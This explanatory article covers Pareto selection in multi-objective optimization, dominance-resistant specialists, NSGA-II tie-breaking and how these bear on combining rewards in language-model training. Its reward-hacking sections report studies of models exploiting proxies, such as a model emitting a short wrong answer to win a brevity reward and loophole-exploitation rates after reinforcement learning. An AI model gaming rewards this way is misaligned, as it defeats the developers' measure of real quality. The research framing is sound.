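# Why Pareto selection keeps degenerate specialists, and what that means for combining rewards

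## Choosing between candidates that have several scores

Multi-objective optimization is the study of how to choose well when every option has more than one score. In drug design, a standard example, a chemist wants a compound that is potent, costs little to make and has few side effects, but one compound is rarely best on all three. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, sort methods by when a person states preferences between the scores. In an *a priori* method, the person first sets weights that combine each candidate's scores into a single number, and the search looks for the candidate with the best number. In an *a posteriori* method, the search returns a set of different trade-offs and the person picks from it afterwards. In an interactive method, the person states preferences during the search.

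Pareto selection is the usual tool for the a posteriori approach. It keeps any candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on every score. This rule also keeps degenerate specialists, which score very well on one or a few measures, often by exploiting them, but are useless for the real purpose. Engineers who search for designs with evolutionary algorithms have long known about this problem, and people who train language models on several rewards at once now have a version of it.

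### Pareto dominance

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, with *m* scores where higher is better, *u* dominates *v* when

$$u_i \ge v_i \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad u_j > v_j \ \text{ for at least one } j.$$

Most of the optimization literature minimizes, so its inequalities point the other way. The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth had the idea earlier.

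Imagine that a language model gives four answers to the same maths question, and that three graders score each answer from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Format | Which answer dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| S | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | G |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | S |

G dominates B because it beats B on everything. S dominates C because it wins on format and ties on correctness and brevity. Neither G nor S dominates the other, since G wins on correctness and S wins on brevity and format. Both are non-dominated, meaning that nothing else in the set dominates them. This is awkward because G is a decent answer, while S is short and tidy but wrong, and nobody who asked the question would want it.

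Whether a candidate is non-dominated depends on which other candidates are in the set. If the model later produced a short correct answer with scores (0.9, 1.0, 1.0), that answer would dominate all four. The Pareto front is a stricter notion, consisting of the score vectors of all candidates that no *attainable* candidate dominates, whether or not anyone has found them yet. A candidate can be non-dominated in the current set and still be far from the front.

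A candidate is weakly Pareto-optimal, a weaker property than Pareto-optimal, if no attainable candidate is strictly better on every score. Answer C qualifies even though S dominates it, because C already has the maximum brevity score of 1.0. A blank page with full marks for brevity qualifies for the same reason, so weak Pareto optimality guarantees very little. In *Weak Pareto Boundary*, Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025) study the regions of points that are weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal. They find that these regions cause evolutionary algorithms to collect dominance-resistant solutions, which are far from optimal yet rarely dominated.

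In practice, the clause about ties can account for most of the usable comparisons. *GPDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with dominance comparisons, counted the usable comparisons in the first 200 steps of earlier training runs. These runs used a small model (Qwen3-1.7B), two rewards (correctness and length), and four responses per prompt. In one run, dominance gave 52,421 pairs with a winner, but only 6,374 of them had a strict win on both rewards. The other 88% or so were tied on one reward, 29,229 on correctness and 16,818 on length.

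Dominance is attractive because nobody has to defend a set of weights. Li, Yang and Liu (2016), in *Pareto or Non-Pareto*, describe it as the weakest assumption one can make about what a decision maker prefers. But it cannot choose between candidates with different strengths, and adding more scores won't help. The course book *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out that, exact ties aside, a Pareto-optimal solution stays Pareto-optimal when more objectives are added. Grading tone and politeness as well therefore won't remove S, and can only give it another way to remain undominated.

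### How an evolutionary algorithm uses the scores

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates over many generations. In each generation, it scores every candidate and picks parents, with better candidates more likely to be picked. It then makes new candidates by recombining parts of two parents (crossover) and by changing parts at random (mutation). Some candidates survive into the next generation.

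Picking parents requires one fitness number per candidate, so a problem with several objectives needs a way to convert several scores into one. The simplest is a weighted sum. Fonseca and Fleming (1995), in *An Overview of Evolutionary Algorithms in Multiobjective Optimization*, trace the main alternative to a 1989 proposal by David Goldberg. Goldberg's method gives rank 1 to every non-dominated candidate, removes those candidates, gives rank 2 to those that are now non-dominated, and repeats until every candidate has a rank. Fonseca and Fleming's own variant ranks a candidate by how many others dominate it. The two methods agree on the four answers above. G and S share the top rank and have the same chance of reproducing, and B and C rank below them. Many later algorithms, including the widely used NSGA-II, then break ties within a rank by preferring candidates with few neighbours, which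 favours S when most of the others are decent all-rounders.

Fonseca and Fleming listed keeping specialists as a possible advantage. Their ranking rewards good performance on any one objective regardless of the others, and recombination might then combine the strengths of two parents. This argument requires the objectives to be fairly independent, and they thought it more likely to hold early in a search than near the end. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025) argue against keeping specialists in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*. If the goals are a predictive model with low error and small size, a tiny model with a large error tends to stay non-dominated, so it survives for many generations although no user would accept it. Everybody agrees that accuracy matters more than size, but Pareto dominance doesn't take that into account.

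### How a language model learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made chatbots such as ChatGPT usable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can follow a user's questions. People then compare pairs of its responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

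The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that people prefer response *y₂* to *y₁* at σ(*r*(*y₂*) − *r*(*y₁*)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. The policy π then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one from before this stage of training, and β sets its size. The same loop also works without a learned reward model. For maths or code, a program can check the answer or run unit tests and hand back a "verifiable" reward.

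A popular algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of *n* responses to one prompt and turns each reward *r_i* into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly to reinforce or discourage that response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. With two successes and two failures, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where the responses nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers drop the division for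 that reason, but Lambert notes that this also weakens the training signal from hard questions that only one sample got right.

The formula takes one reward per response. An evolutionary algorithm can keep both G and S for a hundred generations and let a person choose between them. GRPO can't postpone the choice, because every training step raises or lowers the probability of each response, and training produces only one policy. So a developer with several rewards needs an aggregation rule, a function that turns them into one number. Even a developer who uses Pareto ranks has to convert them into advantages.

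### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward in a way that lowers what its designers wanted it to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective *r\**, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy used in training. Early on, a higher proxy usually means better responses. Under strong optimization, the policy moves toward responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, and there the proxy can rise while *r\** falls. Padding an answer because graders liked long answers is a mild example, as is flattery.

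The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling everything the term covers into one rate, because the mechanisms differ: they include fooling a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests and tampering with the environment in which code runs. It reports one suggestive comparison, though only for one model family under one protocol. On a benchmark of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

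In all of these cases some reward is faulty. The problem with S is slightly different, because each of its scores can be accurate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One test question asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4. A model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem and got it right in 205 tokens, just too long for the brevity reward. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote only the answer template with a 1 in it, which took eight tokens. That response is short, so the brevity reward was accurate, and the failure came from combining the rewards.

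The long correct answer scores (1, 0) on these two rewards and the short wrong one scores (0, 1), so neither dominates the other. Li, Woo and colleagues conclude that Pareto optimality among the rewards is not sufficient when the goal is a true reward that is not one of them.

### Several rewards, or several estimates of one reward

A developer can end up with several scores for each response because outputs are rated on multiple objectives or because the learned reward is uncertain. These two situations are easy to confuse. A 2023 survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists them under separate headings.

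In multi-reward training, the rewards measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. *GDPO* (2026) starts by observing that GRPO, applied to a sum of such rewards, can give the same advantages to quite different reward combinations.

A reward-model ensemble consists of several learned reward models that all estimate the same quality but differ in their errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from the same base model on the same preference data, and they still disagreed about identical responses. The paper attributes this to limited data and the randomness of training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) names three common ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a policy trained on the mean quickly finds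 responses that fool some of the models but not all of them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains a problem with the minimum. The Bradley–Terry formula only fixes differences between rewards, so each model can add its own constant to every score for a given prompt, and the lowest score is meaningless until the models share a scale.

The formulas overlap, but the same numbers mean different things in the two situations. Suppose a response scores (0.1, 1.0, 1.0). If these are scores for correctness, brevity and format, all three may be exactly right. Better measurement would not bring them closer together, and someone has to decide how much brevity is worth. If they are three models' estimates of correctness, they can't all be right. Either the first model has scored a good answer too low or the response exploits flaws in the other two, and better reward models would shrink the gap. A rule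 that suits one situation may therefore be a poor choice in the other.

In multi-reward training, an answer G might score 0.7 on each of correctness, brevity and format, while a useless answer S scores 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0. Selection by dominance keeps S because S beats G on brevity and format. A plain average doesn't separate the two answers either, since both average 0.7.

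## Why a candidate that excels on one score is hard to eliminate

Selection by dominance can fail to remove a useless answer like S, which is short and tidy but wrong, for three different reasons.

S may be a true extreme of the Pareto front. If every better answer must be longer or less tidy, no attainable answer dominates S, and a correct Pareto method has to keep it however long the search runs. A tiny predictive model with a large error is often undominated because every more accurate model is bigger.

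S may instead be a dominance-resistant solution: some attainable answers dominate it, such as the short correct one with scores (0.9, 1.0, 1.0), but the search hardly ever produces one. In principle, more searching would remove S, though perhaps not within a practical amount of searching.

S may also duplicate a candidate already in the population. Dominance requires a strict win on at least one score, so candidates with identical scores never dominate each other. Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009) note in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* that two identical points can both be non-dominated for this reason. Dominance alone therefore does not stop copies of one specialist from accumulating.

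A true extreme and a dominance-resistant solution look the same within a population, because both do very well on at least one score and no other member dominates them. Telling them apart requires knowing what scores are attainable, which is usually what the search was meant to find out.

### A point that almost nothing dominates

It is tempting to assume that a candidate which survives many rounds of dominance comparisons must be close to optimal. Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi (2001), in *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs*, gave a very simple counterexample and introduced the term "dominance-resistant solution" (an MOEA is a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm). Their problem, Test-2, has two variables, *x* and *y*, which can each take any value from −50 to 50. There are three scores, and lower is better on all of them:

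$$f_1 = x^2, \qquad f_2 = (x-20)^2, \qquad f_3 = y^2.$$

The first score is best at *x* = 0 and the second at *x* = 20, so any *x* between 0 and 20 is a reasonable compromise. The third score doesn't conflict with the other two and is best at *y* = 0. The Pareto-optimal points are therefore those with *y* = 0 and *x* between 0 and 20.

| Point (*x*, *y*) | *x*² | (*x* − 20)² | *y*² | Which points dominate it |
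|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 64 | 144 | 0 | none |
| (12, 6) | 144 | 64 | 36 | those with *x* = 12 and *y* between −6 and 6 |
| (8, 40) | 64 | 144 | 1600 | those with *x* = 8 and *y* between −40 and 40 |
| (−3, 10) | 9 | 529 | 100 | almost all those with *x* from −3 to 3 and *y* from −10 to 10 |

The point (8, 40) is very bad on the third score. The point (12, 6) is much closer to the optimal line, but it doesn't dominate (8, 40) because its first score is worse, at 144 compared with 64. An advantage of 1,564 on one score can't make up for a deficit of 80 on another. Dominance doesn't take the size of a difference into account, which Li and colleagues list among its known drawbacks.

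To do at least as well as (8, 40), a point needs an *x* between −8 and 8 for the first score and between 8 and 32 for the second. Only *x* = 8 satisfies both, so the dominating points form a line, which has no area. Ikeda and colleagues used Gaussian mutation, which adds a random number from a bell curve to a variable, and the chance that such a step lands exactly on *x* = 8 is zero. The point (−3, 10) is much easier to eliminate. Its dominating points fill a rectangle that covers 1.2% of the search space, so a random sampler would hit one after about 80 tries.

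The same argument applies to every point with *x* between 0 and 20 and nonzero *y*. These points form a strip 20 units wide in a square 100 units wide, so about 20% of the search space is dominance-resistant solutions.

The one way out is a mutation that changes *y* and leaves *x* unchanged, which can move (8, 40) directly towards (8, 0). Ikeda and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can do this if it stores each variable as a string of bits and flips single bits. But this only works because each variable happens to affect different scores. If someone rotates the problem so that improving the third score requires changing both variables in exactly the right proportion, they expect the bit-flipping algorithm to fail too.

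They then ran two kinds of algorithm on Test-2. The Pareto-based one kept a population of 100 and created one new candidate at a time, rejecting it if anything in the population dominated it. Otherwise, the new candidate replaced a dominated candidate or, if there was none, the candidate in the most crowded area. The other was a predator-prey algorithm from 1999, which doesn't use dominance. Its candidates are the prey, and each predator kills the prey within its reach that is worst on a single score.

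The predator-prey population gathered close to the optimal line, with some gaps. The Pareto-based population spread over the whole strip, out to *y* = ±50. This makes sense because a predator that compares prey only on *y*² can kill (8, 40) as soon as it finds a better one, whatever the other two scores are.

The predator-prey algorithm's predators sometimes kill Pareto-optimal prey too, so it isn't better in general. On a more ordinary problem with two scores, the Pareto-based algorithm covered the front widely and kept very few non-optimal candidates. The predator-prey algorithm either kept many non-optimal candidates or, with shrinking mutation steps, collapsed into a few clusters. Ikeda and colleagues show these results as plots of populations, without statistics over repeated runs. This matters little for Test-2, where the plots match what the geometry predicts. They also proposed α-domination,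 a relaxed version of dominance, as a remedy for candidates that are hard to eliminate.

### Problems that split into blocks

Ikeda and colleagues prove that a whole class of problems, which they call block-separable, behaves like Test-2. In these problems, the variables split into two groups, and each group determines its own scores. For example, a bicycle's frame might determine its weight and stiffness, while its brakes determine its stopping distance and noise. The bicycle is then Pareto-optimal exactly when its frame is Pareto-optimal among frames and its brakes are Pareto-optimal among brakes.

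Now take a bicycle with an optimal frame *x\** and bad brakes *y′*. Write *f_i* for the frame scores. The theorem states that

$$(x, y) \text{ dominates } (x^*, y') \iff f_i(x) = f_i(x^*) \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } y \text{ dominates } y'.$$

A bicycle that dominates this one must be at least as good on every frame score. Since *x\** is Pareto-optimal among frames, no frame can match it on every score and beat it on one, so the two bicycles' frame scores must be equal. The dominating bicycle must therefore be strictly better on at least one brake score. The converse follows from the definition of dominance.

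So a bicycle with excellent brakes and a slightly different frame does not dominate the one with bad brakes, however bad those brakes are. If the frame variables are continuous, the frames with exactly the same weight and stiffness usually have zero volume in the space of frames, so a random search will never find one. Every design that is optimal in one block and bad in the other is therefore dominance-resistant, and these designs normally far outnumber those that are optimal in both. In Test-2, *x* corresponds to the frame and *y* to the brakes.

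A dominance-resistant solution is easier to remove when scores come in coarse steps, such as pass or fail, because many candidates then share the same score and a rival that ties on one block is easy to find. Language-model rewards are often coarse. For example, most of the usable comparisons that *GPDPO* counted involved a tie on one reward. Fine-grained scores make such a solution harder to remove, although they are otherwise more informative.

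Ikeda and colleagues left open whether such solutions cause serious trouble in real problems. Zheng and colleagues point to several problems that contain the regions responsible, including video game map generation and a travelling salesman problem with several objectives.

### Measuring dominance resistance

Zheng and colleagues turn the idea into a number. The degree of dominance resistance of a candidate with score vector *r* is the reciprocal of the probability that a newly sampled score vector dominates it:

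$$\mathrm{DDR}(r) = \frac{1}{\Pr(\text{a sampled score vector dominates } r)}$$

If one sample in 80 dominates the candidate, the candidate's degree is 80. If samples fall evenly over all the attainable score vectors, an assumption that makes the mathematics tractable, the degree is inversely proportional to the volume of the region that dominates *r*. Real algorithms create new candidates near existing ones, so the actual odds of producing a dominating sample can be higher or lower than this assumption implies.

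A weak Pareto boundary consists of the points that are weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal. The degree is infinite for these points because anything that dominates one must tie with it exactly on at least one score. The set of such ties has zero volume, so the probability of hitting it is zero. The point (8, 40) lies on a weak Pareto boundary, since no *x* improves the first two scores of Test-2 at once.

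Candidates near the boundary have a finite degree, which rises as they get closer. How fast it rises depends on a number *ν*, which counts the scores that a point on the boundary cannot improve without making another score worse. At a small distance Δ from the boundary, the volume of the dominating region is proportional to Δ^*ν*, so the degree grows like

$$\mathrm{DDR} \propto \Delta^{-\nu}.$$

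Halving the distance doubles the degree for *ν* = 1 and quadruples it for *ν* = 2. The answer S has *ν* = 2, because it has full marks on brevity and format and could improve only on correctness. A specialist that is nearly perfect on two scores is therefore harder to eliminate than one that is nearly perfect on one, provided both specialists are close enough to their boundaries.

Zheng and colleagues also computed these volumes for a problem with three scores and a flat front, scaled so that each score runs from 0 to 1 on the front. Their fitted curves are 0.0872Δ + 0.308Δ² for *ν* = 1 and 0.295Δ² + 0.419Δ³ for *ν* = 2. Reducing the distance Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the dominating region by a factor of about 13 in the first case and about 113 in the second. When the candidate's bad scores are only slightly worse than those on the front, the order of the two volumes can reverse at larger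 distances.

To see whether this matters in practice, they counted the dominance-resistant solutions near each type of boundary over every generation of 30 runs. On the same flat-front problem, the algorithm MultiGPO accumulated about 302,000 near the *ν* = 2 boundaries and about 16,000 near the *ν* = 1 boundaries, even though the *ν* = 1 boundaries are almost three times as large. The pattern held, with two exceptions, when they varied the shape of the front and the number of scores. But when they varied the sizes of the boundaries, more solutions collected near the *ν* = 1 boundaries in 18 of 30 cases, so *ν* alone doesn't determine where a population gets stuck. The algorithm also uses these solutions as parents, which tends to produce more of them nearby.

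Zheng and colleagues compared six algorithms, some of them designed to cope with dominance-resistant solutions, on 16 problems with weak Pareto boundaries of various shapes and sizes. No algorithm came first on most of them. IMOEA-ARP came first on six problems and MultiGPO on five. Both did worse on the five problems where the front is broken into separate pieces, and either RVEA-iGNG or PREA came first on each of those.

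The size of the boundary greatly affected some algorithms. The table gives the average error, measured as the distance between the candidates found and the true front, for two problems that differ only in boundary size.

| Algorithm | Small boundary | Large boundary |
|---|---|---|
| MultiGPO | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| IMOEA-ARP | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| PREA | 0.07 | 11.0 |
| LMPFE | 0.20 | 236.6 |

Another test shows how hard it is to tell dominance-resistant solutions from true extremes. On a problem whose front had a middle piece and three outer pieces, MultiGPO missed one outer piece entirely, MOEA/D-Gen missed two, and IMOEA-ARP missed all three. MultiGPO and MOEA/D-Gen still had many dominance-resistant solutions in their final populations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these two algorithms mistook the outer pieces for dominance-resistant solutions, which they were supposed to remove.

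### How NSGA-II treats extreme candidates

The trouble so far has come from dominance itself. NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II), the most widely used algorithm in the field, adds to it with its tie-breaking rule. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced the algorithm.

Each generation starts with *N* candidates and produces *N* offspring. The algorithm merges the two groups and sorts all 2*N* candidates into ranked "fronts" by Goldberg's method. It then fills the *N* places in the next generation one front at a time. When a front is too big for the remaining places, the algorithm chooses from that front by crowding distance.

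Crowding distance measures how far apart a candidate's neighbours are. For each score, the algorithm lines up the candidates in the front from lowest to highest. The candidates at the two ends of the line get an infinite distance. For every other candidate, it takes the gap between the neighbours on either side and divides by the range of that score in the front. It then adds up the results:

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{f_k(\text{next}) - f_k(\text{previous})}{f_k^{\max} - f_k^{\min}}$$

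A larger distance is better. Suppose the first front contains five answers scored on correctness and brevity, where higher is better, and only three places are left.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | infinite |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| U | 0.1 | 1.0 | infinite |

P and U survive automatically, although U is almost always wrong. T takes the last place because its distant neighbour U gives it the largest finite distance. The algorithm drops Q and R, two of the most balanced answers. Crowding distance also helps choose parents. NSGA-II draws two candidates at random and picks the one in the better front, or the one with the larger distance if both are in the same front. U therefore wins whenever it is drawn against Q, R or T.

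According to a comment in the original pseudocode, the infinite distance is there "so that boundary points are always selected". This is useful if the goal is to show a user the whole range of trade-offs. But the algorithm finds the ends of the current population, which may not be the ends of the true front.

The rule gives infinite distance to the candidate with the *worst* value on each score as well as the one with the best. With two scores, this adds no extra candidates, since the worst non-dominated candidate on one score is the best on the other. With three or more, it can add some. In Test-2, candidates in the strip with different values of *x* never dominate each other, so they all share the first front. If the whole population lies in the strip, the candidate with the largest *y*², which is the furthest from optimal, gets infinite distance because it is the worst.

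Only a few candidates can benefit from this at any one time. According to *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022), at most four candidates have an infinite crowding distance when there are two scores. Duplicates can raise the number from two to four. Suppose A and B are identical candidates at one end of the front, and D and E are identical at the other. Sorting by the first score may put A and E at the ends of the list. Sorting by the second score may order the ties differently and put B and D at the ends, so all four have an infinite distance.

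In *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts*, Ishibuchi and Pang (2025) ran NSGA-II for 10,000 generations on a standard problem with a straight front and found two copies of the same candidate at each end. They argue that these copies are likely to stay in the population forever because they are always in the first front and always have the best possible crowding distance. With a population of five, this left only one candidate to cover everything in between, and its position looked random. The effect depends on how the sorting is implemented, and losing two places matters much less in a population of 100.

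The tie-break does limit duplicates elsewhere. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) proves that, on a simple problem with two scores, at most four candidates with the same score vector can have a crowding distance above zero. The algorithm removes any further copies first. Protecting extremes can also speed up a search. *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024) attributes NSGA-II's efficiency on one test function partly to the infinite distances.

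### What happens as the number of scores grows

Every extra score is another chance for a candidate to avoid being dominated. To see how quickly this adds up, suppose that there are *N* candidates and that their *m* scores are random and independent of each other, without ties. The expected number of non-dominated candidates is then

$$E_m(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E_{m-1}(i)}{i}, \qquad E_1(N) = 1.$$

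This follows from a result that Chen and colleagues use to analyse algorithms for finding non-dominated points. If the candidates are ranked from best to worst on the last score, the candidate in place *i* scores lower on it than every candidate ahead of it. It is therefore non-dominated only if none of those candidates matches or beats it on all the other *m* − 1 scores, which means it must be non-dominated among the first *i* candidates when the last score is left out. On average, *E*_(*m*−1)(*i*) of those *i* candidates are non-dominated on the remaining scores. Because the scores are independent, the candidate in place *i* is as likely as any other to be one of them. Its chance is therefore *E*_(*m*−1)(*i*)/*i*, and adding up the chances for all the candidates gives the formula.

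With one score, there is always exactly one winner. With two, the formula becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, which *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* also gives. For 100 candidates, the sum is about 5.2. The table gives the expected number for 100 candidates and for eight, which is closer to the number of responses GRPO might compare for one prompt.

| Number of scores | Non-dominated out of 8 | Non-dominated out of 100 |
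|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 93.8 |

When three scores are pure noise, more than half of a group of eight candidates is non-dominated, even though none of them has to be good.

For a fixed number of scores *m*, the expected number of non-dominated candidates approaches (ln *N*)^(*m*−1)/(*m*−1)! as the population size *N* grows. *Maxima in hypercubes* (2005) traces the history of this result through several decades of papers. The approximation is poor for small populations. For 100 candidates and three scores, it gives 10.6, while the exact figure is 14.3.

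*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) derives the number of scores at which dominance stops removing candidates, which is about 2.885 × ln *N* for *N* candidates. Near this threshold only a handful of candidates are dominated, and well above it almost certainly none are. The threshold is about 13 scores for 100 candidates and only about 40 for a million, so a bigger population hardly helps.

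Real scores are rarely independent. Fewer candidates are non-dominated when the scores tend to rise and fall together, and more are when the scores conflict. Conflict is the usual reason for using a Pareto method. According to Chen and colleagues, the expected number of non-dominated candidates for two scores grows roughly as √*N* when the scores are negatively correlated, compared with ln *N* when they are independent. For 10,000 candidates, that is about 100 rather than about 9.

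When nearly every candidate is in the first front, the ranking barely distinguishes between them and survival depends on the tie-break, crowding distance, which works badly in this role. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) examines a problem in which each candidate is a string of *n* zeros and ones, divided into blocks, and the *m* scores count the zeros and the ones in each block. Every candidate is Pareto-optimal, so the only task is to find all the different score vectors. At most 4*n* + 2*m* candidates can have a crowding distance above zero, because each score takes only a few values and only the first and last candidate with each value, in sorted order, contribute. With 40 bits and eight scores, at most 176 candidates can have a distance above zero, while there are 14,641 score vectors to find. All the other candidates tie at zero, so NSGA-II can easily discard score vectors it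 has already found.

*A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) proposes a "truthful" distance that is positive for exactly one candidate per score vector in the population. With this change the algorithm solves the bit-string problem efficiently, whereas the original takes exponential time. The new distance also removes the protected duplicates that Ishibuchi and Pang observed. But it only changes how the algorithm breaks ties, so a dominance-resistant solution still shares the first front with the good candidates.

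## Judging whether specialists help or harm a search

A specialist that dominance can't remove takes up a place in the population and may become a parent. Two studies in genetic programming, which evolves formulas and computer programs, reach opposite conclusions about whether this harms the search. In one, useless specialists filled much of the population and nearly stalled the search. In the other, preventing specialists from becoming parents made the search fail more often.

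### Tiny formulas that crowd out accurate ones

*Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Liu, Virgolin and colleagues, 2022) studies the search for a formula that fits a data set. The algorithm stores each formula as a tree whose nodes are operations, variables and constants, so *x* + 3 has three nodes. Mutation replaces a random branch of the tree with a new one, and crossover replaces it with a branch from another formula. The algorithm minimizes both the error and the number of nodes. People want small formulas because they are easier to understand, and a search for accuracy alone tends to produce very long ones.

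Liu and colleagues ran NSGA-II 30 times on the Airfoil data set, with a population of 500. Small formulas soon made up most of the population. Single-node formulas, which can only be one variable or one constant, stayed above 30% of the population throughout, and formulas with more than 20 nodes hardly ever appeared.

The most accurate one-node formula is a true extreme of the front, so nothing dominates it or its copies. The search finds it within a few generations, long before it finds good larger formulas.

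All these copies might be harmless if they were good parents. To find out, Liu and colleagues measured *evolvability*, the chance that a parent produces an accurate offspring. NSGA-II found too few large formulas for this measurement, so they ran a search for accuracy alone 100 times, with different size limits, and collected the best formulas. They then drew random parents of each size, mutated them, and counted how often the offspring were more accurate than 90% of the collected formulas. They did the same for crossover with each pair of sizes.

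Larger parents produced accurate offspring more often under both mutation and crossover. In crossover, the size of the formula that received the new branch mattered, but the size of the donor did not. A tiny formula is therefore a poor starting point but a good donor. The pattern was similar on a second data set and with other definitions of an accurate offspring.

Liu and colleagues call the takeover by poor parents "evolvability degeneration". Almost twenty years earlier, other researchers had found a more extreme version, later named "population collapse", in which the whole population turns into copies of a single one-node formula and can't evolve further. One later paper argued that mutation is enough to prevent this. But Liu and colleagues used mutation, and small formulas still took over, although the population slowly recovered.

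Their remedy, evoNSGA-II, limits how many formulas of each size can survive. In every generation, it calculates, for each parent size, the share of offspring that beat the population's median accuracy. It then scales these shares into limits that add up to the population size. If the shares are 5% for one-node parents, 15% for five-node parents and 30% for fifteen-node parents, and the population has 100 places, the limits are 10, 30 and 60. The algorithm fills the next generation front by front as NSGA-II does, but skips a formula if its size has reached the limit. If places are left over, it resets the counts and starts again from the first front.

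Liu and colleagues tested evoNSGA-II against seven other algorithms, four of which use relaxed forms of dominance, on ten data sets with 30 runs each. They compared hypervolume, the area of the score space that the discovered formulas dominate, which can be at most 1.21 here. On the training data, evoNSGA-II was significantly better in 64 of the 70 comparisons and worse in one. On unseen data, it was better in 50 and worse in one.

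| Algorithm | Training hypervolume on Airfoil | Average over ten data sets |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.652 | 0.830 |
| NSGA-II with duplicates ranked last | 0.780 | 0.911 |
| evoNSGA-II | 0.799 | 0.917 |

Ranking duplicates last gives more than 90% of the average improvement. evoNSGA-II was better than this simpler method on four data sets, worse on one and not significantly different on five. This suggests that most of the harm came from the number of copies, and that one copy of each tiny formula does little damage. The limits by size helped more with a population of 5,000, where evoNSGA-II was better on six data sets and worse on none.

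Liu and colleagues suspect that the problem extends beyond formulas. Deleting random parts always makes a formula smaller, but making it more accurate requires the right parts in the right order. Whenever one objective is this much easier than another, candidates that are good only at the easy one can fill the population before the search makes progress on the hard one.

### Specialists that lead to working programs

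Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, found the opposite when they evolved short computer programs. Each program had to pass a set of tests, such as producing the right output text for a given input text. The usual way to choose a parent is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random (seven here) and picks the one with the lowest total error.

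Lexicase selection compares programs on one test at a time instead of adding up their errors. To choose each parent, it shuffles the tests and keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first test. Among those, it keeps the ones with the lowest error on the second test, and so on until one program is left. If several programs are still tied after the last test, it picks one at random.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total error | Chance of selection |
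|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| L | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25% |
| M | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

In this made-up example, there are no ties for the lowest error, so the first test determines the winner. M wins if test 1 or test 2 comes first, so it becomes a parent half the time despite its very high total error. Total error can also be misleading. Helmuth and colleagues give an example of a program that is almost exactly right on one test but crashes on another, and the penalty of one million for the crash far outweighs its other errors.

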